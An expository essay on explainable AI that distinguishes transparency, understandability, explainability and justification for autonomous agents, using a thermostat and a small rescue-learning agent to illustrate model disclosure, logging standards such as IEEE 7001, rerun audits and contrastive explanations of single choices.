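# Explaining an autonomous agent's behaviour: transparency, understandability, explainability, and how they differ from showing that a choice is right

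## Three senses of explanation and the question each answers

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its situation and selects actions without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include thermostats, warehouse robots and programs that trade shares. When such a system does something surprising or harmful, people ask for an explanation, but they may want different things. Some want to see the system's workings, some want to be able to understand those workings, and others want to know what caused a particular action. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that deals with these requests, use the words transparency, understandability and explainability for them, but disagree about which word refers to which request.

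The agents considered here choose by a *formal decision model*, a mathematical rule that turns an agent's inputs and internal state into a choice or a probability for each choice. Because we can write this rule down, we can tie each request for an explanation to definite facts.

### The parts of a decision model

Take a thermostat that reads the room temperature once a minute. Single readings are noisy, so the device keeps a running estimate of the temperature and moves it, each minute, a fifth of the way towards the new reading:

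new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (reading − old estimate)

If the estimate is below 20 °C, the heating runs. Otherwise it stays off.

The numbers 0.2 and 20 are *parameters*, which stay fixed while the agent runs. The estimate is the agent's *state*, which changes. The line of arithmetic is the *governing equation*, which calculates the next state from the current one. This equation, the choice rule (heat below 20 °C) and the readings together determine everything the thermostat does.

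Suppose the estimate is 22 when somebody opens a window, and the readings drop to 18 and stay there whether or not the heating is on. The estimate then runs 21.2, 20.56, 20.05, 19.64, and the heating comes on at the fourth reading. The gap between the estimate and 18 shrinks by a fifth each minute, so after *t* minutes the estimate is 18 + 4 × 0.8^*t*, which gets arbitrarily close to 18. This settling towards a stable value or pattern is called *convergence*.

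Some researchers would hesitate to call this device an agent. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, consider systems that sense their environment, reason about their observations and goals, and act in a goal-driven way. But the same parts appear in agents that make weightier choices. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, simulated islands where agents cross bridges to find food and sometimes fall into the water. Any agent that crossed the same bridge that day can attempt a rescue, at the risk of drowning too, or ignore the call. Each agent has a courage value between −1 and +1, each accident has a random stream level from the same range, and the agent attempts the rescue when its courage exceeds the stream level. Courage is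 part of the state because it changes with experience, while the learning rate, 0.1, is a parameter. When an attempt lowers the agent's score, the update rule makes the agent less likely to attempt a rescue in future. Under a selfish scoring scheme, in which every rescue attempt lowers the agent's score, the agents eventually stop attempting rescues.

### Three questions, and a fourth

Transparency answers the question "What is inside?" An agent is *transparent* when its model's equations, parameters, state and inputs are open to inspection, whether or not anyone inspects them. The thermostat would be transparent if it had its two numbers and two rules printed on its casing, a display for the current estimate, and a log of the readings.

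Understandability answers the question "Can this person follow it?" An agent is *understandable* to somebody who can grasp how the model works well enough to predict it, so understandability always depends on the person. An engineer can read the thermostat's equation and compute the fourth estimate, while a child may grasp only that "the heating comes on once the room has been cold for a few minutes", which is still enough to predict the heating correctly on most days.

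Explainability answers the question *What produced this behaviour?* Behaviour is *explainable* when we can account for it by the facts about the model that produced it and that would have altered it had they been different. The heating stayed off through three readings of 18 °C because the estimate began at 22 and moved only 0.2 of the way towards the reading each minute. At 0.6, the first cold reading would have brought the estimate down to 19.6 and the heating would have come on at once. The colour of the casing is also a fact about the thermostat, but changing it would have made no difference, so it isn't part of the explanation. This causal notion of explanation is an old one. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts a definition from Josephson and Josephson, by way of a well-known survey by Miller: "An explanation is an assignment of causal responsibility."

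Miller's survey also stresses that explaining is a social process, in which one person gives another information until the listener understands. This description is true of everyday explanation, but it doesn't separate the second question from the third. An account of what caused an action can be correct even if the listener doesn't understand it.

One can also ask whether the choice was right, for example whether the heating *ought* to have stayed off with a newborn asleep in the room. The answer is a *justification*, and the question is of a different kind from the other three. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* (a paper for the 2026 COINE workshop), where they separate epistemological questions about why agents make certain decisions from ethical questions about whether anyone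 can give good reasons for them.

### Cases that pull the senses apart

An engineer who opens the thermostat's casing gets all three kinds of explanation at once, which is probably why people use the terms interchangeably. It is harder to get all three at once from other systems.

A large neural network computes its output by passing the input through many layers of weighted sums. If a company publishes every weight, the network is transparent by the standard in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019), because its structure and its input-output relation "can be written down in mathematical terms". (The same paper does not apply the label "design transparent" to features that developers chose by rule of thumb, such as the number and size of the layers.) Yet reading a billion weights at one a second would take nearly 32 years, and the reader would still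 have no better idea of what the network will do next. Stenseke worries that if the networks of agents like those in the island simulation were scaled up, their inner mechanics "might be as impenetrable as a human brain". So the network is transparent but, as far as anyone can tell, understandable to no one. It is harder to say whether it is explainable, because a computer can derive any output from the weights and the input, but finding the facts whose change would have altered that output takes much more work than running the sums.

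The reverse case is a system whose behaviour everybody can predict but whose workings are hidden. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, give a simple example. A person may know that a system returns x² − y² for any inputs x and y without knowing which of infinitely many algorithms it uses. The system might square both numbers and subtract, multiply x + y by x − y, or look up the answer in a table. Zhou and Danks argue that some people need only this kind of intelligibility. People who are affected by a system but neither build nor operate it control at most the inputs, so they need to know how different inputs would have led to different results. Users instead need to know what the system is for and under which conditions it works. Only engineers, who may have to change the system, need to know its architecture, parameter values and internal states.

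One might object that the sealed case should not carry much weight, since prediction without a view of the mechanism tends to fail exactly when it matters. A householder can still predict the thermostat well on ordinary days after its casing is glued shut. But suppose its estimate is 21 °C when an open door lets in 18 °C air for a single minute. The estimate dips to 20.4 °C and the heating stays off, though a householder who has only seen long cold spells may well have expected it to come on. Zhou and Danks grant the general point that trust based on reliability alone is fragile, because one does not know whether a new case falls within the normal range. Someone can therefore understand a sealed device only over the range of conditions they have met. They can also probe it with test inputs to learn which inputs make a difference, but this does not replace disclosure, since many different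 sets of parameters and rules could give the same results.

A third sort of case can arise even when the model is neither huge nor sealed, because understandability also depends on the reader's training. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, describes a model that forecasts hourly rainfall at a beach from equations with coefficients. A meteorologist who examines the coefficients might recognise an incoming cold front, while a beachgoer without that training sees only that the chance of rain is close to nil. The derivation is the same for both of them, so the forecast is equally explainable to each and differs only in how understandable it is. Broniatowski's other example is a warning light on a car's dashboard that came on because the car's software detected irregular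 fuel flow. That is a good explanation, but it is of little use to a driver who needs to know whether to visit a mechanic.

### How researchers use the words

Other papers use these terms differently. Verhagen and colleagues collected published definitions of transparency, understandability, explainability and *interpretability*, and found that each of the four had been defined at least once as how understandable the system is to humans.

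The main dispute about *transparency* is whether a system can be transparent if nobody can understand it. Many writers define the term so that a person must be able to understand the system. Lipton's 2018 taxonomy, which *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) restates, divides transparency into three aspects. Simulatability means that a person can follow each step from input to decision. Decomposability means that each component has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means that a person can understand how the learning algorithm works. Under this definition, the network with published weights is not transparent at all, or only very partially.

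*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) applies the same taxonomy to an agent's decision model, and is about as close as published work comes to the division between inspecting, following and deriving. The agent had learned docking by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network is adjusted by trial and reward. The paper approximates it with a linear model tree, a set of branching tests on one input at a time, with a linear formula at the end of each branch. The tree is simulatable only if it is not too deep and its inputs mean something to people, or at least to experts. It is decomposable at any size. It is also always algorithmically transparent, which in this paper means that mathematical tools can analyse it, rather than that people can comprehend the learning algorithm. Transparency therefore seems to cover several properties,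 and adding branches can destroy simulatability, which depends on the reader, while leaving the other two intact.

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define transparency still more strictly. They call a system transparent when the account of its logic is both explicit, meaning that the intended user readily understands it, and faithful, meaning that it matches the logic that actually made the decision. Small decision trees meet both conditions, but deep networks do not. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) quotes Chen and colleagues, who define agent transparency as how well an interface helps people comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Woodgate and colleagues require less. They treat transparency as the availability of relevant information to an observer, which for an artificial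 agent includes its decision-making mechanism, parameters and goals. They add that the observer may not be able to use any of this information.

*Explainability* has the same trouble in a sharper form. Rosenfeld and Richardson define it as the human user's ability to understand the agent's logic, and write

E = I(L(R × F, T)).

Here L is the learning algorithm, R the training records, F their features (such as age or height) and T the category to predict. I is an interpretation, a function that returns a representation of L's logic, and E is the explanation, which the paper equates with the understanding the user reaches. Two users can get different explanations from the same interpretation, as the paper notes, so explainability in this sense varies from person to person.

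Verhagen and colleagues reply that this is understandability under another name, and that what Rosenfeld and Richardson call interpretability is explainability. They call transparency and explainability active and objective, because the system does them and the computation does not depend on the user's state of mind. They call interpretability and understandability passive and subjective, because they reflect what a particular user knows. Transparency means disclosing information, while explainability means clarifying it. A rescue robot that announces "we should search through the kitchen" has disclosed a decision. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, it has clarified the decision by linking it to a cause. In their view, disclosure makes a system interpretable, and clarification makes it understandable with less mental effort.

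Separating what a system offers from what a person takes away seems right, and it answers Rosenfeld and Richardson well. Verhagen and colleagues also hypothesise that clarification leaves people with more knowledge than disclosure does, and they sketch an experiment to test this. Other researchers draw the line between disclosing and clarifying in different places. Verhagen and colleagues assign "what" questions to transparency and both "how" and "why" questions to explainability, whereas in the robotics paper *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025), transparency covers "what" and "how", and people are left to infer the "why".

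In the kitchen example, the robot's sentence is a report about its decision process, and such reports can be wrong. The definitions tend to overlook this problem. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing AI agents, counts an agent's plain-language account of its reasons as one tier of transparency and inspection of its internal components as a higher tier. *Joint Action Language Modelling* says that a language model's step-by-step reasoning can provide transparency, but notes that the steps may contain errors because the model generates them too. An inspector who reads the thermostat's parameters off its casing avoids this problem if the casing is accurate.

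Broniatowski draws a different distinction, between explanation and interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, down to individual parameter values if necessary. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to its users' goals and values. Suppose software sorts job applications and marks one candidate "not eligible". The explanation is that the algorithm had identified certain profiles as minimally acceptable and that this candidate's qualifications, taken together, fell short of them. The interpretation concerns whether such sorting serves the interview process. A classifier that sorted by age or ethnicity would serve it poorly, however exactly the explanation described its mechanism.

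Woodgate and colleagues define explainability more broadly, as the availability of reasons for a phenomenon. They discuss both causal explanations and normative ones, which appeal to commitments and prohibitions. They call a person's understanding interpretability, and treat it as a relation between an object and an observer, which may be another machine. The observer's information makes the object interpretable to the extent that it reduces uncertainty or improves predictions. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Virtue ethics in autonomous agents*, ask that devices "operate transparently", by which they mean that people can predict the moral evaluation of a decision.

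### The usage adopted from here on

From here on, each term has the meaning tied to its question. Transparency means access to the model, understandability means a given person's grasp of it, and explainability means deriving a piece of behaviour from the facts that made the difference. These meanings only approximately match those in the four main terminologies.

| Source | Their term | Nearest equivalent here |
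|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | Explainability | Understandability |
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | Transparency | Understandability, plus a faithful account of the logic |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Transparency | Transparency, with the system itself as the discloser |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Explainability | Explainability, with the system itself as the explainer |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Interpretability, understandability | Understandability, in two degrees |
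| Broniatowski | Explanation | Explainability |
| Broniatowski | Interpretation | Partly understandability, partly justification |
| Woodgate and colleagues | Transparency | Transparency |
| Woodgate and colleagues | Interpretability | Understandability |
| Woodgate and colleagues | Explainability | Explainability and some justification |

The main reason for separating these properties is that each needs its own kind of evidence. An auditor checks transparency by looking at what the developer has disclosed. Checking understandability requires testing whether people who observe the agent can predict what it will do. Checking explainability requires changing the model, for example by raising the 0.2 to 0.6 and running the same readings again to see whether the heating comes on earlier. If a single word covers two of these properties, readers can mistake a good result on one for a good result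 on the other.

The law sometimes requires one specific kind of explanation. Under the US credit rules that Broniatowski cites, a lender who turns down an application must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A correct list of factors might meet this requirement even if it leaves the applicant puzzled, but an easy-to-follow story does not meet it if the factors in the story played no part in the decision.

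This usage counts a network of a billion published weights as transparent. Rosenfeld and Richardson would object that a system nobody can see through hardly deserves the name, and their objection fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But the usage does distinguish developers who publish their weights from those who withhold them, and outsiders can run, test and alter a published network even if they cannot follow it.

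## Disclosing the model: what has to be open to inspection

A network's published weights reveal a lot about an agent, but usually not enough for an outsider to work out what it did on a particular occasion. The agent's behaviour also depends on what it sensed, what it had learned by then and, if it chooses partly at random, which random numbers it drew. So a transparent agent needs both an open model and an open record of what happened while it ran. A very small agent makes it easier to see what each should contain.

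### The rescue model

As an illustration, suppose an agent repeatedly meets someone in trouble and either helps or ignores them. It resembles Stenseke's island rescuers but learns only one number, and it does not model any real robot. It combines two standard parts, error-correcting learning and a softmax choice rule, with numbers that keep the arithmetic short.

Helping costs the agent 1 and gives the other person 3. The agent's reward for helping, *u*, is

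u = −1 + 3w

where *w* is the weight the agent puts on the other person's welfare. At *w* = 0 it counts only its own cost, and at *w* = 1 it counts the other person's gain as fully as its own. Here *w* = 0.5, so *u* = 0.5. Ignoring the person always gives 0.

The agent does not know *u* in advance. It keeps an estimate of the value of helping, *Q*, which starts at 0. After each act of helping,

Q becomes Q + a(u − Q)

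The error, *u* − *Q*, is the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate *a*, here 0.1, is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time. The thermostat's estimate moved towards its readings in the same way. When the agent ignores somebody, *Q* does not change.

The choice rule is

chance of helping = 1 / (1 + exp(−bQ))

where exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The parameter *b*, here 4, sets how strongly the estimate sways the choice. At *b* = 0 the agent helps half the time whatever it has learned, while a very large *b* makes it nearly always take the option with the higher estimated value. A softmax rule gives each option a score of exp(*b* × its value) and picks each option with a probability proportional to its score. Ignoring has value 0 and so scores 1, which makes the chance of helping exp(*bQ*) / (exp(*bQ*) + 1), the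 same formula in another form.

To turn the chance into a choice, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent helps if the number is below the chance. Suppose the first four encounters go as follows.

| Encounter | Q beforehand | Chance of helping | Random draw | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.31 | Helps |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.550 | 0.62 | Ignores |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.550 | 0.53 | Helps |
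| 4 | 0.095 | 0.594 | 0.58 | Helps |

### What to disclose

Seven things have to be open to inspection, and each leaves a different gap if it is missing.

1. The choice rule. An inspector who saw only the column of *Q* values might guess that the agent helps whenever *Q* is at least 0, and the second encounter would then make no sense.
2. The governing equation, which here is the rule for updating *Q*. Without it, the 0.095 before the fourth encounter is a bare number, and nobody can say how the agent's experience led to it.
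3. The parameter values. The equations alone show that the chance of helping rises with *Q*, but not whether a draw of 0.58 was low enough at the fourth encounter. That depends on *a*, *b*, *w* and the two payoffs.
4. The starting state. If *Q* had started at −0.1, the same agent with the same draws would have ignored the third person.
5. The inputs received. If the log does not show when the agent detected somebody in trouble, an hour without a rescue could mean that it ignored people or that it never noticed any.
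6. The random draws. *Q* and the chance of helping were the same at the second and third encounters, yet the agent ignored one person and helped the other. Only the draws, 0.62 and 0.53, account for the difference.
7. Where the parameters came from. An inspector can trace a choice to *w* = 0.5 without knowing whether a designer picked that number, a survey of users suggested it or a training run produced it. Why the agent has this weight and not another then stays unexplained.

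The developer can put the choice rule, the equation, the parameters and their origin in a document that is written once and revised when the agent changes. The starting state, inputs and draws belong in a log of each run. Dennis and Fisher (2018) make a similar division in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. Their ways to scrutinise a machine's ethical reasoning include inspecting the design documents that set out its rules and reconstructing a decision after something has gone wrong.

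### Rerunning the agent

A third party can test whether the disclosure is complete by rerunning the agent from the record and checking that it makes the same choices. For the rescue agent, the tester sets *Q* to 0, feeds in the four encounters and the four draws, and compares the results with the log. The tester should be an outsider, because developers can fill a gap from memory without noticing it. The test covers every item except the origin of the parameters, since an agent runs the same way wherever they came from.

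The tester only has to replay the recorded inputs, not recreate the world. This works until the agent's choice first differs from the log. After that, the later inputs may no longer apply, since a person whom the agent had ignored might have called out again, so the tester should look for the fault at the first mismatch. The log doesn't need to list every random draw. Most programs get their random numbers from a generator that turns one starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence, so recording the seed and the exact version of the generator is enough. If the log has neither the draws nor the seed and version, the tester can check only whether the agent helps about as often as it should, and can't reproduce any single choice.

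Exact reruns are difficult with larger systems. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe a method that replays the events of an accident to divide responsibility among robots, software agents and human supervisors. An exact replay, they write, needs fixed model weights, software that always returns the same output for the same input, and simulated environments with recorded seeds. Even this can fail when a server handles several requests at once, because the order in which it adds up numbers changes, which changes the rounding errors. They therefore run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. If a company offers its model only over the internet and the output varies, they replay the events repeatedly instead, and report a statistical confidence level and a score for how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones. This is weaker evidence, but it may be the best a customer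 of such a company can get.

The log also has to be genuine, since a doctored log can be rerun successfully too. Du and Chen point out that after an accident, everyone with money at stake has a reason to dispute the records. In their system, each agent signs its messages cryptographically, and a recorder seals them at intervals so that any later change is detectable.

As with the sealed thermostat, different parameters can give the same behaviour, so a match doesn't prove that the agent uses the disclosed numbers. A rescue agent with *w* = 0.75 that gave the other person 2 instead of 3 would also have a reward of 0.5 for helping, and would make the same choices. Only inspecting the machine can show which numbers it uses.

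### The IEEE 7001 levels

The rerun test is pass-or-fail, and few products on sale would pass it. The IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, took a more gradual approach in its standard 7001. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5 (the maximum achievable), separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level is a requirement that a system either demonstrably meets or does not.

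In the paper's abbreviated requirements for robots, level 2 for accident investigators is a data logger that keeps a date- and time-stamped record of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs (actuators are the motors and other parts that act on the world). At level 3 the logger must also follow an existing open or industry standard and record the robot's high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. For users, level 1 is a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?"

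The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. This definition includes understandability, so a manual can count towards transparency for users even though it discloses no equation.

If the rescue agent had a level 4 logger, the reason logged for the third encounter might be "chance 0.55, draw 0.53" or "person in distress". The abbreviated wording of level 4 seems to allow either, though only the first would help anyone rerun the agent. Certifiers may get more of the model. According to the paper, the higher levels for certifiers may require source code, everything needed to repeat the developer's tests and, for systems that learn, the make-up and origin of the training data. Anyone who wanted to rerun the agent would need both the certifier's documents and the investigator's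 log.

Not every product needs the top levels. In one of the paper's worked examples, a fictional company planning a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals chooses level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The rescue agent does learn, so its makers could not use the same justification. But a system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, which for a robot could mean only having a user manual. Winfield and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to state only that a system complies, and they want the level for each group reported.

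The draft has since become a full standard. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, approved on 8 December 2021 and published on 4 March 2022. An engineering catalogue still listed IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) as active and most current in August 2026. According to its IEEE summary, the standard sets requirements for designers to meet but includes no advice on how to build transparency in.

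### A recorder for robots

Alan Winfield, the roboticist who chaired the standard's working group, had already argued for a logger in *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017). The paper proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. The internal states help explain why something went wrong. Many driverless cars carried only simple event recorders, whose data, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, showed "only what went wrong, not why". For robots that reason about ethics, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends recording the sequence of internal states in that reasoning just before an accident.

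*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out the idea as a draft specification. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. One record identifies the robot, a second summarises what the recorder holds, and the rest store operational data such as motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, spoken or typed commands, and a code for each decision with an optional reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected". The same record holds eight infrared readings, six at 0.05 and two higher, at 0.23 and 0.15. An investigator can check the stated reason against these readings.

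This format would be an awkward fit for the rescue agent. It has no dedicated field for parameters or random draws, although manufacturers could put them in fields they define themselves. When the memory is full, the newest records overwrite the oldest, so the starting state is among the first data lost. Logging *Q* at every encounter would solve this by letting a tester start from the oldest surviving record instead of from the beginning.

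A log can help explain a robot's behaviour even if it contains no equations. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's data recorder has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that relayed data from the flat's sensors, that its own cameras and navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. Interviews reveal that a cleaner wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and that it failed to raise the alarm because its inputs were missing and faulty. Someone who had studied only the robot's decision rule would have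 found nothing wrong with it. The group later staged accidents with volunteers. In the one described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), the investigators again considered witness testimony alongside the recorder's data.

### How disclosure fails

An undocumented default, a value that software supplies when nobody specifies one, can make a disclosure incomplete even when the developer is honest. Suppose the rescue agent's documents leave out *b* and the tester's software fills in 1. The rerun agent's first choice still matches the real agent's, because at *Q* = 0 the chance of helping is one half for any *b*. The second choice also matches. At the third encounter, the chance is 0.512 instead of 0.550, so with a draw of 0.53 the rerun agent ignores a person whom the real one helped. A tester who stopped after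 two encounters would have accepted the disclosure as complete.

A mismatch between the disclosed version and the one running is harder to notice. Suppose an update doubled the learning rate to 0.2 while the published figure stayed at 0.1. With these draws, all four choices still match. The mistake shows only in the state, because *Q* before the second encounter would be 0.1 in the real agent's log but 0.05 in the rerun. So it is worth comparing the states as well as the choices, and logging which version was running. The 2022 recorder draft by Winfield and colleagues requires the robot's name and manufacturer but makes its version number optional, which seems a mistake for any robot that receives updates. The European draft standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May, has a section on logging events that may indicate a substantial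 modification of the system.

A system can also disclose more than anyone can use. At the sampling rates suggested in the recorder draft, a robot writes 43,200 motor and sensor records and 8,640 camera images a day, and a reader may need only one of them. The visualisation tools at level 5 of the IEEE draft are one way to deal with this. Another is to sort the information by who needs it, using the vocabulary in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). For the rescue agent, a single page with the two equations, the payoffs, the three parameter values and their origin would serve most readers better than the full log, as long as the log is available to anyone who wants to check the page.

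Full logs also threaten privacy when the agent works in somebody's home, because the camera images and voice clips that would help an investigator expose the people in them. Winfield and colleagues note that transparency is in tension with privacy and with security, which often relies first on secrecy. Their fictional vacuum cleaner company protects privacy by logging the robot's decisions but no personal data. A care robot like Rose's could hardly do the same, because its inputs include the people around it.

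## Explaining one choice from parameter values and the equation

Suppose the rescue agent's makers have disclosed the model and kept a full log. After a few hundred encounters, the agent helps a stranger, and somebody asks why. The model and log contain the answer, along with much that had nothing to do with the choice. To find the answer, the explainer states which alternative the questioner has in mind, puts the agent's parameters and its state at the time into the choice rule, calculates the probability of the choice, and changes one parameter at a time to see which made the difference.

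### Deriving the probability

The obvious contrast is between helping the stranger and ignoring them. By this time *Q*, the agent's estimate of the value of helping, has settled at the true reward, which is −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. With *b* = 4, *bQ* is 2, and the choice rule gives

chance of helping = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.135 = 0.88

At the first encounter, when *Q* was 0, the same rule gave a 0.5 probability of helping. Experience has since raised that probability to about seven in eight.

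The calculation shows that the disclosed numbers lead to 0.88. It doesn't show which of them matter, because a number can be disclosed without affecting this choice.

### Changing one parameter at a time

Before changing anything, the tester has to decide whether to freeze the agent's state or let the agent relearn after each change. The weight on the other person's welfare, *w*, does not appear in the choice rule and affects behaviour only through the rewards from which the agent learns. If a technician lowered it from 0.5 to 0.2 a moment before the encounter, *Q* would still be 0.5 and the agent would still help with a probability of 0.88. With the state frozen, only *Q* and *b* make a difference, so the test shows what in the agent produced the choice at that moment. If the agent relearns, the test also shows why *Q* had the value it did. Most people who ask why the agent helped probably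 want to know that too, so in the table below *Q* settles again after each change.

| Change | Settled Q | Chance of helping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| *w* from 0.5 to 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.17 |
| Cost of helping from 1 to 2 | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| Benefit to the other person from 3 to 1 | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| *b* from 4 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Learning rate *a* from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Starting *Q* from 0 to −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

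The learning rate and the starting state (the last two rows) don't help explain this choice, although an outsider needs both to rerun the agent. They mattered for earlier choices, before *Q* had settled.

The parameter *b* has a more limited role than *w*. As long as *Q* is positive, no positive value of *b* brings the chance of helping below one half. So *b* partly explains why the agent helps 88% of the time instead of 73%, but it doesn't explain why the agent helps more often than it ignores.

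The size of each change in the table is arbitrary, which can mislead. A tester who lowered *w* only to 0.4 would get a chance of 0.69 and might conclude that the weight hardly matters. Solving for the tipping point, where *Q* settles at 0 and the chance is one half, is more informative. Setting −1 + 3*w* = 0 gives *w* = 1/3. The corresponding tipping points are 1.5 for the cost and 2 for the benefit. The agent tends to help because it counts other people's gains at half the value of its own, and at these payoffs any weight above a third makes helping more likely than not.

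The tipping point also gives more information than a single "what if". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that a counterfactual, such as "at *w* = 0.2 it would probably have ignored her", reveals nothing about a decision function beyond that one point, yet people tend to draw conclusions about nearby cases. They can safely do so for the rescue agent because the equation shows that the chance rises steadily with *w*, so it is below one half for every value of *w* below a third. Someone who could only test a sealed agent at *w* = 0.2 could not be sure what it would do at 0.1 or 0.3.

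Changing one parameter at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Lowering *w* to 0.4 leaves the chance at 0.69, and so does raising the cost to 1.3, but doing both drops it to 0.40. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, which Miller (2018) recommends to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, allows for such cases because a cause can be a set of facts, provided that different values for them would have prevented the outcome and that the set has no irrelevant members. A tester can easily try every pair of changes on a model with half a dozen numbers, but the number of combinations rises quickly as models grow.

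### Which facts to cite

The table leaves four relevant facts: the weight, the cost, the benefit and *b*. Few people who ask a casual "why?" want all four. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They expect one or two causes, selected to fit a contrast between what happened, the *fact*, and what the questioner expected instead, the *foil*.

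The same fact can have several foils. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. Suppose the rescue agent helped the stranger but had ignored a man in the same trouble an hour earlier, and that another company's agent, with *w* = 0.2, usually ignores such people. "Why did it help her?" could then have three different answers, depending on the foil.

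| Foil | What made the difference |
|---|---|
| It could have ignored her | *w* is above the tipping point for this cost and benefit |
| The other company's agent usually ignores people like her | *w* is 0.5 in one agent and 0.2 in the other |
| It ignored the man an hour earlier | The random draw |

The last answer follows from a rule that the philosopher Peter Lipton called the Difference Condition. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. The weight was 0.5 on both occasions, so it can't explain the difference, even though it is a cause of the agent's helping anyone at all.

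People often ask why something happened without stating the foil. According to Lipton, treating "why did it help?" as "why did it help rather than not help?" amounts to asking for all the causes. Miller suggests asking the person for the foil or inferring it from what they would have found normal. Normality also affects which causes people choose. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but people explain it by the seals because oxygen is present at every launch. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about a man who died in a car crash and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read that he had taken an unusual route home tended to imagine a different route, while those who read that he had left work early tended to imagine a different departure time.

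If most rescue agents have a weight of 0.2, people will want to hear about this agent's weight of 0.5. If all of them have a weight of 0.5 but rescues usually cost 2, people will want to hear that this one cost only 1. Nothing in the equation makes one fact more important than the other. What counts as normal depends on the listener, but an honest explainer selects only from the facts that pass the change test, and those are the same for every listener.

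Merhout and Inclezan's *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* includes a working program that answers contrastive questions. Its agent draws up nurses' schedules under twenty policies and incurs penalty points for breaking them, such as 3 points for going against a nurse's preference, or 5 plus the number of missing nurses for an understaffed shift. When a user asks about a decision, the program builds a schedule in which the agent decided otherwise and checks it for penalties. One nurse, Zelda, prefers day shifts. Putting her on nights would go against her preference and add 3 penalty points, which explains why the agent put her on days.

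This method varies the action and keeps the parameters fixed. The equivalent answer for the rescue agent would be that ignoring the stranger would have brought it 0 instead of 0.5. That is true, but explaining why helping is worth 0.5 to this agent requires *w*. The method can also give a wrong explanation for an agent that learns. If the cost of helping had risen to 2 that morning, ignoring the stranger would have brought the agent more, but it would still have helped with probability 0.88, because it acts on its estimate, which would not yet have reflected the increase.

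### Explaining the odds and explaining one outcome

The derivation so far explains the probability of helping, but the questioner asked about a particular choice, which also depended on the random draw. Suppose the draw for the stranger was 0.31, which is below 0.88, so the agent helped her. At *w* = 0.2, the probability would have been 0.17, and the same draw would have led the agent to ignore her. The weight therefore affected this choice as well as its probability.

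If the draw had been 0.10 instead of 0.31, the agent would have helped at both *w* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.2, since 0.10 is below the 0.17 chance of helping at the lower weight. Lowering the weight would have cut the chance of helping by four-fifths but not changed this choice. The minimum weight at which the agent helps depends on the draw, and is *w* = 0.27 for a draw of 0.31 and *w* = 0.15 for a draw of 0.10. An explanation of the chance of helping therefore doesn't always explain a single choice, and "she was saved because the agent gives enough weight to others" needs checking against the log.

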